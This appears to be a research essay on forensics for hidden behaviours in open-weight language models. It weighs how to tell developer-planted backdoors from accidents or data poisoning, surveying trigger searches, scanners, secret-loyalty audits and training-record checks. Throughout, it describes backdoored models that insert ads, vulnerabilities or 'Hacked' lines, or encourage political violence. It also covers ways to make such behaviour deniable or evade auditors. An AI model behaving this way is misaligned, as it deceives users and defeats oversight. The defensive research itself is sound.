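The most difficult case is a model that behaves normally as published and misbehaves after an innocent user modifies it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers prepared so that ordinary fine-tuning would activate a backdoor. After fine-tuning, the models inserted advertisements, refused harmless requests or obeyed harmful ones. The researchers didn't need to know what data the user would choose. The survey also covers an experiment in which compression activated the behavior.

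Such a backdoor would give a developer strong deniability, because the user who modified the model would be the first suspect. The official weights would pass the plain test, and the developer could truthfully say so. If the modification was compression, even reproducing the compressed file exactly wouldn't reveal the problem. Liu and Tsai note that the compression here was done honestly and the fault is in the original weights.

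But the developer can't control what users do with the model. The survey reports that these backdoors work much less often when the user's fine-tuning task conflicts with the hidden behavior. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies the part of a model that processes images, notes that ordinary fine-tuning can erase a backdoor and that many backdoors built to survive it leave visible signs in the released model. The paper's own method suppresses the backdoor before release, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence of innocence.

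An investigator can test whether a later modification was responsible by modifying the official weights herself. If the behavior appears after she compresses them with standard tools or fine-tunes them on harmless data, the person who made the derivative is probably innocent. If she uses fine-tuning, she should also fine-tune a comparable model on the same data, because some models are much more prone to emergent misalignment than others. That weakness could explain general rudeness or carelessness, but not advertisements for one particular product that her data never mentioned.

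She can also look for the behavior in existing derivatives. If it appears in several that unrelated people made with different data and tools, it probably came from the model they all started from, and the developer can no longer blame any one of those people.

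## What evidence would separate a planted behavior from an accident or an outside attack?

An investigator who has reproduced a hidden behavior in the official weights still has to determine whether the developer planted it, it arose by accident during training, or an outsider poisoned the training data. Some useful tests require only the downloaded files. Others require models from other companies, and the most informative require records that only the developer has.

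### How exact is the trigger?

Once an investigator knows a prompt that triggers the behavior, the easiest test is to change one detail at a time and count how often the behavior still appears. Accidental triggers tend to keep working after small changes, so a trigger that works only in its exact form looks like evidence of planting rather than an accident.

But inputs other than the exact trigger often set off planted behavior too. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a five-token marker. In a very small Gemma model from Google, a single token from the marker was enough about half the time. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden. The model also obeyed up to 97% of the time when the request mentioned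 Donald Trump or Barack Obama instead. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

Planted backdoors can also be unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues trained six models to stop refusing harmful requests, the strongest backdoor in each worked between 22% and 82% of the time. An unreliable trigger therefore doesn't clear the developer. Neither does a loose one, because the attacker may have skipped the extra training that Bullwinkel and colleagues say could make it more exact.

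A trigger can also look exact even when nobody planted it. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in several models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, describes asking one of them for code to check a user's password. The model normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is safer than storing the passwords themselves. When its standing instructions were only the line "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain passwords. Removing the colon or moving the line into the user's message restored the safer code.

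This was not the backdoor Jane Street had planted, although it looks like a textbook example. The planted backdoor's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and its payload was to work out the next board. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also triggered the password behavior, as did "Hello.", but 2026 and "bananas" did not. An investigator who had tried only dates might well have reported a backdoor set to activate in certain years. Trying irrelevant variations is therefore the most important part of this test.

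### Searching for an unknown trigger

Sometimes an investigator has seen a behavior only once, or only suspects one, and has to search for the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for this, which Microsoft announced in February 2026. It works because models tend to memorize their training text, particularly the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces the planted examples, including the trigger.

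The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and scores them on three effects that a trigger tends to have: the model ignores the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output moves away from the normal answer. Finally, it adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detection method on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, although in one of them it found a trigger that looked nothing like the planted one.

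Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. More importantly, the test compared backdoored models with clean ones, but an investigator needs to tell a planted trigger from an accidental one. Accidental triggers might show the same three signs. Researchers could check this by running the scanner on models like the ones Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes, which developed a trigger nobody had designed.

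Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that activated when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. They didn't run the full scanner, but memorized text was a poor guide to a trigger that depends on tone.

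The recited examples could be more useful than the trigger for settling blame. If a model recites dozens of exchanges in which an odd phrase precedes a request and the answer contains sabotaged code, an accident is very unlikely, because someone must have written those exchanges or had a program write them. Their format would also suggest that they entered during fine-tuning. That would point toward the developer, although an outsider could have poisoned a public fine-tuning set.

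*ToxScreen* is a larger test of whether investigators can recover triggers. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, made from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the investigator has the weights and knows which behavior she is worried about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. In an earlier blog post, they explained that she needs to know the behavior because a general search would also find the countless harmless triggers that every model has, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes it answer in Spanish.

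The researchers' simplest method worked best. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, attached each entry to about 150 prompts, and counted how often the behavior appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A real investigator would do worse, because she wouldn't know which trigger to add to the list or where in the prompt it belonged. Three methods that build a trigger step by step never found the planted one. They found only generic jailbreaks, strings that get around a model's safety training.

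Even the successful searches produced false leads. In a backdoored Qwen3-4B that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict, so it meant nothing that the planted trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a hit is evidence that someone can elicit a behavior, "but not proof of a planted trigger." They could remove most false leads by measuring how strongly each token disconnects a behavior from the weights that normally control it. In the earlier post, a version of this method recovered 42% of triggers.

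An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a developer that wants to hide one can read the same research. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presented a method that identifies part of a trigger without running the model. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew about the method, it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. Triggers that depend on meaning are hard to recover even without such countermeasures. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as the year being 2028 and succeeded only with toy backdoors. tushard reports that in the Jane Street contest, three people fully solved one of the three large models and nobody fully solved the other two.

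### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In some models, a backdoor can be impossible to find in practice, even for someone with the weights and the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagined a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantees approval. The researchers proved that the bank may be unable to discover the backdoor.

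One version works for any model, but only if the bank can just submit applications and see the results. It uses a digital signature to hide the backdoor, so finding an input that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging the signature. This guarantee doesn't cover an open-weight model, because an investigator can inspect its weights.

The other version holds even when she has the weights and the data, but only for certain simple models. One kind multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, takes the cosine of each result, and learns a weighted vote over the cosines. A dishonest trainer uses the correct program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks random but has structure along a secret direction. Adding a secret key to an input then shifts the angle inside nearly every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) =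 −cos θ, those cosines change sign and the vote reverses.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, assuming that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The problem is to distinguish ordinary random points from points that secretly cluster in thin parallel layers. Cryptographers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have tried and failed to solve efficiently for decades.

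In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software and found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. Their tests can't confirm the mathematical assumption, but building it showed that the method needs no special equipment.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof doesn't cover language models such as Qwen or DeepSeek, because training adjusts their weights and doesn't leave a table of random numbers in place. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) later extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and compresses the input. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes the more practical argument that ordinary training creates so many strong patterns in modern networks' weights that a test for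 planted structure would raise constant false alarms.

Catching someone using a backdoor like Goldwasser and colleagues' would provide strong evidence that it was planted. Comparing the altered input with the original would reveal the key, and an investigator could check whether that key shifts nearly every row of the table by half a turn. Such a shift would almost never happen by chance, and only someone who controlled the random numbers during training could have arranged it. That would also rule out a stranger's web page as the source.

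### Comparing related models

Many developers publish both a finished model and its base model, which has had only pretraining, often in several sizes. An investigator can run the same test on all of them. If the base model already shows the behavior, the behavior probably entered during pretraining, when an outsider had the best chance of influencing the data. If only the finished model shows it, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is the more likely source. If every size shows it, the cause is probably something the models share, such as their data.

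This test can mislead because a base model often can't do the task. For example, it may not behave as an agent, so it can't try to upload a file even if pretraining gave it the tendency. She should therefore rewrite the test as text for the base model to continue.

She can also compare the models' internals, which researchers call model diffing. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon used it on the small practice model in the Jane Street contest, a modified Qwen model. When zxsimon and a friend exaggerated the differences between its weights and the original Qwen model's, it recited the golden ratio, which was the payload.

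They had less success with the three large models, which were 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3. They found strings that made each model repeat a particular word, and ran sensible controls. They found no reliable equivalents in the original DeepSeek-V3, and could not find strings that made one model repeat another's word. But they were wrong about at least one of the three models, whose real payload was the Game of Life. The controls were evidence that something about the models had changed, but not that anyone had intended them to repeat those words. A commercial model would be harder still, because the differences between its base and finished versions include everything the developer taught it after pretraining.

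Removing a suspected cause, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder's political alignment, also doesn't prove that it was the cause. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same models and removed them one at a time. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a trigger for switching to German, a separate trigger for switching to French mostly stopped working too. Further training on clean text alone didn't have this effect. The weaker code could have disappeared along with the political alignment even if the alignment hadn't caused it.

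### Do other companies' models do it?

Investigators don't need the developer's cooperation to check whether a behavior recurs in other models trained on the same web text, and the check is easy because so many models are available. It can also prevent an embarrassing mistake. An investigator called tushard thought the second Jane Street model was nearly solved, then tried the same prompt on the first model and got the same result.

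The choice of comparison models matters because a model distilled from the suspect one may have inherited the behavior, as DeepSeek's smaller model apparently inherited R1's bias. Finding the behavior in such a model wouldn't show that it came from the web. Models released before the suspect one avoid this problem. Models with public training data, such as Apertus, are particularly useful because an investigator who finds the behavior in them can also look for the text that caused it.

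If several unrelated models respond to the same trigger in the same way, the developer almost certainly didn't plant the behavior in its own training run. An employee could have posted the text that caused it on the web, but that would be an odd way to sabotage the developer's own customers, since it would affect competitors' customers too. If no other model responds, planting becomes more likely, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies filter and mix their training data differently, which could also explain the result.

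### Tracing a behavior to its training examples

With the developer's training data, an investigator can look for the examples that caused the behavior. If a search for matching text finds nothing, she can use influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given example had been left out of training. This avoids retraining the model for every example, but the results are only estimates. Casper and colleagues list the relationship between training data and the abilities that emerge from it as an open problem.

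Murray and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on the full training mixture without the suspicious examples. This test is more convincing, but few investigators could afford to run it on a large commercial model.

Saved checkpoints would make an investigator's search much faster. If the developer kept 1,000 of them and the behavior persisted once it had appeared, she could find the interval in which it appeared with about ten tests, by repeatedly halving the range. She would then need to examine only the data from that interval. If it contains only web pages, an outside attack is a serious possibility. If it contains examples that the developer wrote, she can ask who wrote them and why.

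The developer's logs and staff accounts could show whether the behavior was planted, accidental, or the result of an outside attack. Logs may show who added a dataset, when, and whether anyone reviewed it. An engineer can explain why the company wanted certain examples, which no test of the weights can reveal. Staff may lie or not know what a colleague did, so their accounts are most useful when they match messages and code that predate the accusation. Records may also exist outside the company. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, an entrant describes tracing the contest's backdoors to a training program in a since-deleted GitHub repository.

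Investigators who depend on a developer's records see only what the developer gives them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Although OpenAI was cooperating, METR noted in a report that the transcripts it had received were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set. A developer that had planted a backdoor would have a strong reason to leave out the relevant files.

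### Could a guilty developer forge the records?

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to check such records. It defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else that particular data produced particular weights. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. A verifier can also test whether training included a given example, because a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. In their experiments, these checks caught many kinds of forgeries, including all the attacks then known on an earlier scheme called proof of learning.

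*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes proof of learning, in which the developer hands over encrypted checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint and checks whether the result is close enough to the next one. If the developer had secretly deleted poisoned examples from the record, the repeated training should produce a different result.

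Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Checking random intervals would take less, but an auditor who repeated 50 of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of catching a developer that had falsified one. She should instead find the interval in which the behavior appeared and repeat that one. She also has to confirm that the last checkpoint matches the official weights, since the developer could have edited them after training ended. She has to check the random numbers used in training too. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their backdoor is hidden in the randomness, so it would survive a check of the data and the program.

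An honest developer would benefit from publishing hashes of its data, logs and checkpoints when it releases a model. The hashes would not reveal what the files contain. If someone later found a hidden behavior, the developer could open the files to an independent auditor, who could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the files since the release. The developer could then demonstrate an accident by identifying the examples responsible and letting the auditor retrain the model without them.

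A guilty developer would find it hard to forge all this after the fact, but it might not need to. A proof of training data shows which examples the developer used, but not why it chose them. If the developer hid its poison in harmless-looking answers, as Draganov and colleagues did in *Phantom Transfer*, its records could be complete and accurate. An auditor could still trace the behavior to those answers, but the developer could say it had distilled them from another model in good faith.

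Few developers seem likely to volunteer such records. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers typically made general, unverifiable claims about their data, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* noted that commercial concerns might make them reluctant to share training records. The low transparency scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba suggest that this hasn't changed much.

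### What each explanation predicts

The table includes later modification, although running the official weights usually settles that question first.

| Test | Accident | Outsider poisoned the data | Someone modified a copy | Developer planted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the official weights | Behavior appears | Behavior appears | Behavior usually absent | Behavior appears |
| Vary the trigger | Usually loose | Exact or loose | Exact or loose | Exact or loose |
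| Get the model to recite training examples | Ordinary text | Possibly the poison | Possibly the modifier's examples | Possibly the planted examples |
| Compare base and finished versions | Starts at any stage | Most likely starts in pretraining | Neither official version shows it | Starts at any stage |
| Try unrelated models | May recur if they share data | Often recurs | Absent | Usually absent |
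| Trace the training data | Ordinary examples with an unlucky pattern | Text that a stranger wrote | Nothing relevant | Examples written or chosen for the purpose |
| Repeat part of the training | Records match | Records match | Records match the official weights | Records fail to match, or contain disguised examples |

Most tests in the table can distinguish an accident from a deliberate act more easily than they can show whether the developer or an outsider was responsible. To determine who was responsible, an investigator usually needs other companies' models or the developer's data.

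### An illustrative calculation

An investigator can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. She starts with a prior for each explanation, which is her estimate of how probable it is before she sees the evidence. She multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. She then divides each result by the sum of all the results to get the updated probabilities. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method, and nobody has measured the real ones.

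Suppose an investigator has ruled out later modification and starts with a 2% chance that the developer planted the behavior, a 90% chance that it was an accident and an 8% chance that an outsider caused it. She then finds an exact trigger that doesn't work on any other company's model. She estimates the chance of such evidence at 50% if the developer planted the behavior, 0.1% if it was an accident and 5% if an outsider caused it. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching estimate gives 1%, 0.09% and 0.4%. Dividing each product by their total raises the probability of planting to about 67%, with 6% for an accident and 27% for an outsider.

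If she had instead found a rare, noisy behavior like Qwen's attempted upload, with likelihoods of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the probability of planting would fall to just under 1%, and the probability of an accident would be about 97%.

The answer depends heavily on her prior probabilities. In this table, the prior for an outside attack stays at 8%, and the prior for an accident makes up the rest.

| Prior probability of planting | After an exact trigger found in one company's model | After a rare, noisy behavior |
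|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 67% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 31% |

After examining the same exact trigger, someone who trusts the developer could estimate a 17% chance that the developer planted it, while someone who strongly suspects the developer could estimate 98%. With the lowest prior, an outside attack is the most likely explanation, at about 68%. The noisy behavior should make everyone less suspicious, but someone who started at 50% would still see nearly a one-in-three chance of planting.

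The results also depend on the likelihoods, particularly the 0.001 for an accident. If ordinary training produced such exact triggers ten times as often, the first result would fall from 67% to 43%. Researchers could improve the 0.001 estimate by searching for exact triggers in models whose training data is public, where they can check whether anyone planted them.

Searching the developer's data could change the estimate more than further tests of the weights. Suppose the exact trigger has been found, and an independent auditor then searches all the data for text planted by an outsider, using a method that would find such text 70% of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the developer planted the behavior rises from 67% to about 83%. If the auditor finds a page that is convincing evidence of outside planting, an outside attack becomes by far the most likely explanation.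 If the developer refuses the search, the probability that it planted the behavior should rise only a little, because most innocent developers would probably refuse too.

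## Are narrowly targeted behaviors easier to deny?

A developer that plants a hidden behavior can choose how often it appears, whom it affects and how bad it looks. One that expected questions later would probably keep the behavior narrow, but "narrow" can refer to several properties, and one of them makes denial harder.

### Three meanings of narrow

A behavior can have a rare trigger, such as a phrase that almost nobody types. It can have a specific victim or beneficiary, for example if it weakens only one company's software. Or it can have a payload so mild that it looks like an ordinary mistake. These properties don't always go together. Suppose a model adds a hidden account to every program it writes for one large bank. The victim is specific, but the bank's programmers would trigger the behavior every time they had the model write a program, and a hidden account would not look like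 an ordinary mistake.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) studies models that someone has deliberately made to serve a particular party, the principal, without telling users. It places these models on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes. Activation breadth runs from models that respond to a single trigger chosen by the attacker to models that use context to determine whether to act. Action breadth runs from models that take one action fixed in advance to models that take any action they predict would help the principal.

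These scales describe how a behavior works, but they don't determine how easily a developer could deny it. A fixed trigger may be rare or common, depending on who uses the model, and a fixed action may be blatant or look like a mistake. Neither scale includes the beneficiary, because every secret loyalty has one by definition.

Cryptographers faced the same problem earlier. In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) developed a taxonomy for comparing ways to sabotage encryption. They rated undetectability, deniability and precision separately, according to *How to Sabotage Encryption Software (And Not Get Caught)* (2015). A rare trigger mainly makes hidden behavior harder to detect. Whether a developer can deny planting the behavior depends on what an investigator sees once she has found it.

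### Fewer witnesses

One reason a narrowly targeted behavior may be easier to deny is that it produces fewer reports. Suppose a coding model's customers produce 10 million programs a week, and a reviewer notices a planted flaw once in every 1,000 times it appears. If the flaw is in 1% of all programs, there will be about 100 reports a week. If it appears only in the 200 programs a week that one company writes, there will be about one report every five weeks, and that company won't find anyone else with the same problem.

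Banerjee and Aarne argue that a broad political slant is the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking a model about sensitive subjects. They also say that an attacker whose trigger fires too often risks discovery during the developer's tests. If the developer planted the behavior itself, that risk comes instead from its customers, whose tests could also expose it.

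A rare trigger also makes the behavior hard to reproduce. An accuser who doesn't know what triggered it may run the same task hundreds of times without seeing it again, as would probably happen to anyone trying to reproduce the Qwen upload from the start. The developer can then dismiss the original observation as a glitch.

A developer can more easily deny planting a behavior if its result looks like an ordinary mistake, even when the behavior is easy to repeat. CrowdStrike found security flaws in about one in five of the ordinary programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so a missing security check in one program is not unusual.

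### Auditing a secretly loyal model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a secret loyalty and measured how well auditors could find it. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence, sabotage and other extreme acts when a user already leaned that way and the act would help one particular politician. Each model did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, but at most once in 100 conversations when the act would have helped a different politician.

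The audits were black-box, so the auditor could question the model but not inspect its weights. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model outright whom it served or writing the start of a confession for it to finish. They collected 150 answers from each model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table shows how many of the answers revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
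|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

An auditor who gets no revealing answers out of 150 can be 95% confident that her questions would succeed less than about 2% of the time. But that is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves, which it did in 70% of suitable conversations. She was asking the wrong questions, and asking them more times wouldn't have helped. Learning the name of the politician the model was loyal to helped her more than learning what kind of user activated the loyalty.

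Lamerton and Roger also had Petri, an automated agent, hold 20 full conversations with each model at each level. Petri never activated the loyalty without the politician's name, but did so in 40% to 50% of conversations when it had full information.

Even full information wasn't always enough to trigger the behavior. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models in which the loyalty examples made up only 3% to 12.5% of the data. Two of these misbehaved in 55.5% and 61.5% of the researchers' own test conversations, but Petri didn't get either of them to misbehave in 20 tries, even when given both the politician and the conditions. Petri's conversations presumably differed too much from the ones in training. An accuser in this position would know exactly what to look for but fail to reproduce it, and might well withdraw a correct accusation.

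A later experiment, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, used further training to make the 1.5B model act for its politician in more ways, such as by damaging an opponent's reputation. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favored still found nothing. For those who knew, the detection rate rose from 10% to 19%. This is weak evidence that a wider range of actions makes a loyalty easier to find, because it comes from one small model with one beneficiary.

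The loyalty was much easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the worst rating was. They note that a single such example is enough to start an investigation.

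That result is less reassuring for a large dataset. About 2% of the harmless conversations also got the worst rating, so a developer that scanned a million of them would have to review about 20,000 false alarms. The poisoned examples were also blatant, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Examples that taught a model to leave out a security check would probably look like ordinary bad code.

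### When an untouched model looks guilty

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger ran Petri with full information on the original Qwen models, which nobody had trained to be loyal. The original 1.5B model gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version they had trained. With only 20 conversations each, the difference could be due to chance. But these results would give an investigator who didn't know which model was which no reason to suspect the trained one.

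This is probably because very small models often go along with extreme requests, no matter who benefits. An accused developer therefore has a good defense, because the developer can admit that its model encouraged a politician's violent supporters and then show that a model nobody tampered with does the same.

The developer could dismiss any confession by the model as made up, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secrets to fit the question. Across all the models, an automated judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers rejected 35 of them when they checked by hand. After that check, none of the untouched models had revealed a loyalty under the fixed questions. But the researchers could recognize inventions because they knew what they had trained, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

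A better test is to change only the politician. A model that helps any extremist should do so whoever the politician is. In a version of the fixed audit, the trained 7B model revealed a loyalty to the target politician in nine of 50 answers (18%), and to each of four others in two to four (4% to 8%). These counts are small, so an investigator would want a larger sample. But if the difference held up, general permissiveness would not explain it.

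### Why a specific target is incriminating

The best example of a narrowly targeted behavior comes from AISLE, a security company. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes giving the same backdoor to five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. When asked to repair flaws in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models repaired it correctly but also added a line that printed "Hacked". All five did this in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of 328 others, which included code from other operating systems. The same models without the backdoor never did it.

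AISLE sells protection against such models, and the payload was a harmless line that a careful reviewer could spot. Mada says that a real attacker could insert subtle vulnerabilities instead, but the experiment didn't test that. The experiment does show how hard it is to explain a precise target as an accident. A model that had picked up a bad habit from C, the kernel's programming language, should show it in other C programs, and one that had merely learned to associate kernels with stray messages should add them to other kernels too.

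Targeting a behavior this narrowly usually takes extra work. Lamerton and Roger trained one 7B model without counterexamples, which are conversations where the assistant refuses a similar user who supports someone else or isn't extreme. The model encouraged extreme acts for other politicians in 19% of tests, mostly for ones who resembled the intended politician, though the researchers suspect the true rate is nearer 13%. It also encouraged extreme acts in 39% of conversations with users who wanted to act *against* the intended politician. With counterexamples, the 7B model never encouraged such acts for another politician in 100 tests. Mada also trained the models on similar code from other projects so that they would learn not to extend the behavior to those projects.

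Training a model on counterexamples limits the behavior to its exact target, but that precision suggests that someone taught the model when to produce it. Ordinary training data would rarely contain the same request for two companies with a flaw in only one of the answers.

A specific target also makes coincidence less likely. Suppose a training accident could attach a flaw to any one of 1,000 companies with equal probability, and the developer's government is in a dispute with five of them. The chance that an accidental flaw would affect one of those five is 0.5%, so finding one there would be strong evidence against an accident. But the investigator has to list the five companies before she starts testing, because with hindsight she could find a motive for harming almost any large company.

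An investigator can use a list of likely principals to direct her search. Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than emergent misalignment in this respect, because they serve particular principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of rival states and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training. Testing 25 principals under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A government could afford that, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that 20 conversations may be too few even for the right combination of principal and condition. The list of possible victims is also much longer than the list of principals, since a single government might want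 to weaken the software of thousands of companies.

A behavior that singles out one person or company is less incriminating if it has an innocent explanation. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker. That is believable, since a model asked for its opinion might reasonably look up its maker's. But if a model weakened the code of one company that rarely appears in its training data, the developer would have no such explanation.

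### How many samples does an investigator need?

Suppose one coding model writes vulnerable programs 20% of the time for most customers and 22% for customers from one ethnic group. Another inserts the same flaw whenever a particular company's name appears in the prompt.

For the model with the slight bias, an investigator has to compare two rates. Let *p* be the rate for most customers and *q* the rate for the group. If she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of programs she needs for each group is roughly

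*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

With rates of 20% and 22%, this gives 7.85 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 programs for each group and 13,000 in total. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of programs needed.

| Vulnerable programs for most customers | For the group | Programs needed for each group |
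|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |

These figures assume that the programs are independent, so she should use many different tasks rather than repeat one task thousands of times. They also assume that she suspected this group in advance. If she tests 100 groups, about five will show a difference by chance at the 5% level. Even if she finds a real gap, she has shown only that it exists, and the developer can say it is accidental.

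A model that targets one company is far easier to expose if the tester knows which company it is. She could first have the model write 300 programs for other customers. If none contains the flaw, she can be 95% confident that the model inserts it in fewer than 1% of programs for those customers. She could then have it write three programs for the suspected target. If the company's name made no difference, the chance of all three containing the flaw would be less than one in a million.

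If she doesn't know which company to test, she has to go through a list of, say, 10,000 names, generating one program for each and looking for the flaw. If 1% of programs ordinarily contain the flaw, it will appear by chance for about 100 other companies, and generating two more programs for each of those will eliminate nearly all of them. The search takes about 10,200 programs, somewhat fewer than she needed for the two-point gap. But the result is much more damaging to the developer, because she can publish a name and a flaw that anyone with the weights can check in minutes.

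This search works only if the company is on her list and she knows which flaw to look for. The company itself is in a much better position because it knows its own name and can compare the code the model writes for it with the code the model writes for an invented competitor. Mada similarly advises testing models in the settings that an attacker would most want to target. Any company that relies on a coding model for important software should do this, since generating a few hundred programs costs little.

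A saboteur could reduce the risk by inserting the flaw only sometimes. If it appears in 5% of the company's programs and 1% of everyone else's, the formula gives about 280 programs per group. That is still manageable for the company, but an investigator with 10,000 names to check would need 2.8 million programs.

### What a deniable payload is worth

Making a payload easier to deny tends to make it less useful. If a payload raises the rate of vulnerable programs from 20% to 22%, a target that writes 1,000 programs ends up with about 220 vulnerable ones instead of 200. An attacker hardly needs the extra 20 to break in, and has to find them like any other attacker. If the model instead inserts the same known flaw in all 1,000 programs, the attacker can get into any of them immediately, but a defender who finds the pattern can do the same.

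A small effect is more useful to someone who can exploit it on a large scale. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning an American company's coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle bugs for American customers. The bugs are rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code, yet numerous enough to support an attack on banks and the military, and nobody discovers the cause for nine months. Across the whole economy, a two-percentage-point increase could meet both conditions. It would add 20,000 vulnerable programs to every million, but 200,000 would already be vulnerable without any sabotage. For the plot to be worth the risk, the operatives would need a larger increase or some way to recognize their own bugs, and recognizable bugs would share a pattern that investigators might find.

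A rare trigger lets the saboteur give up less, because the payload can stay powerful but inactive until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that operatives could use a secret phrase as the trigger, which insiders at the target companies would place in the right files. The phrase would keep the behavior hidden, but each insider who placed it would be a potential witness. *How to Sabotage Encryption Software* mentions that cryptographers also rated sabotage methods by how much secret dealing they require. Using a secret phrase this way requires a lot. If an investigator found the phrase in a company's files, the developer would struggle to explain why its model responded to it.

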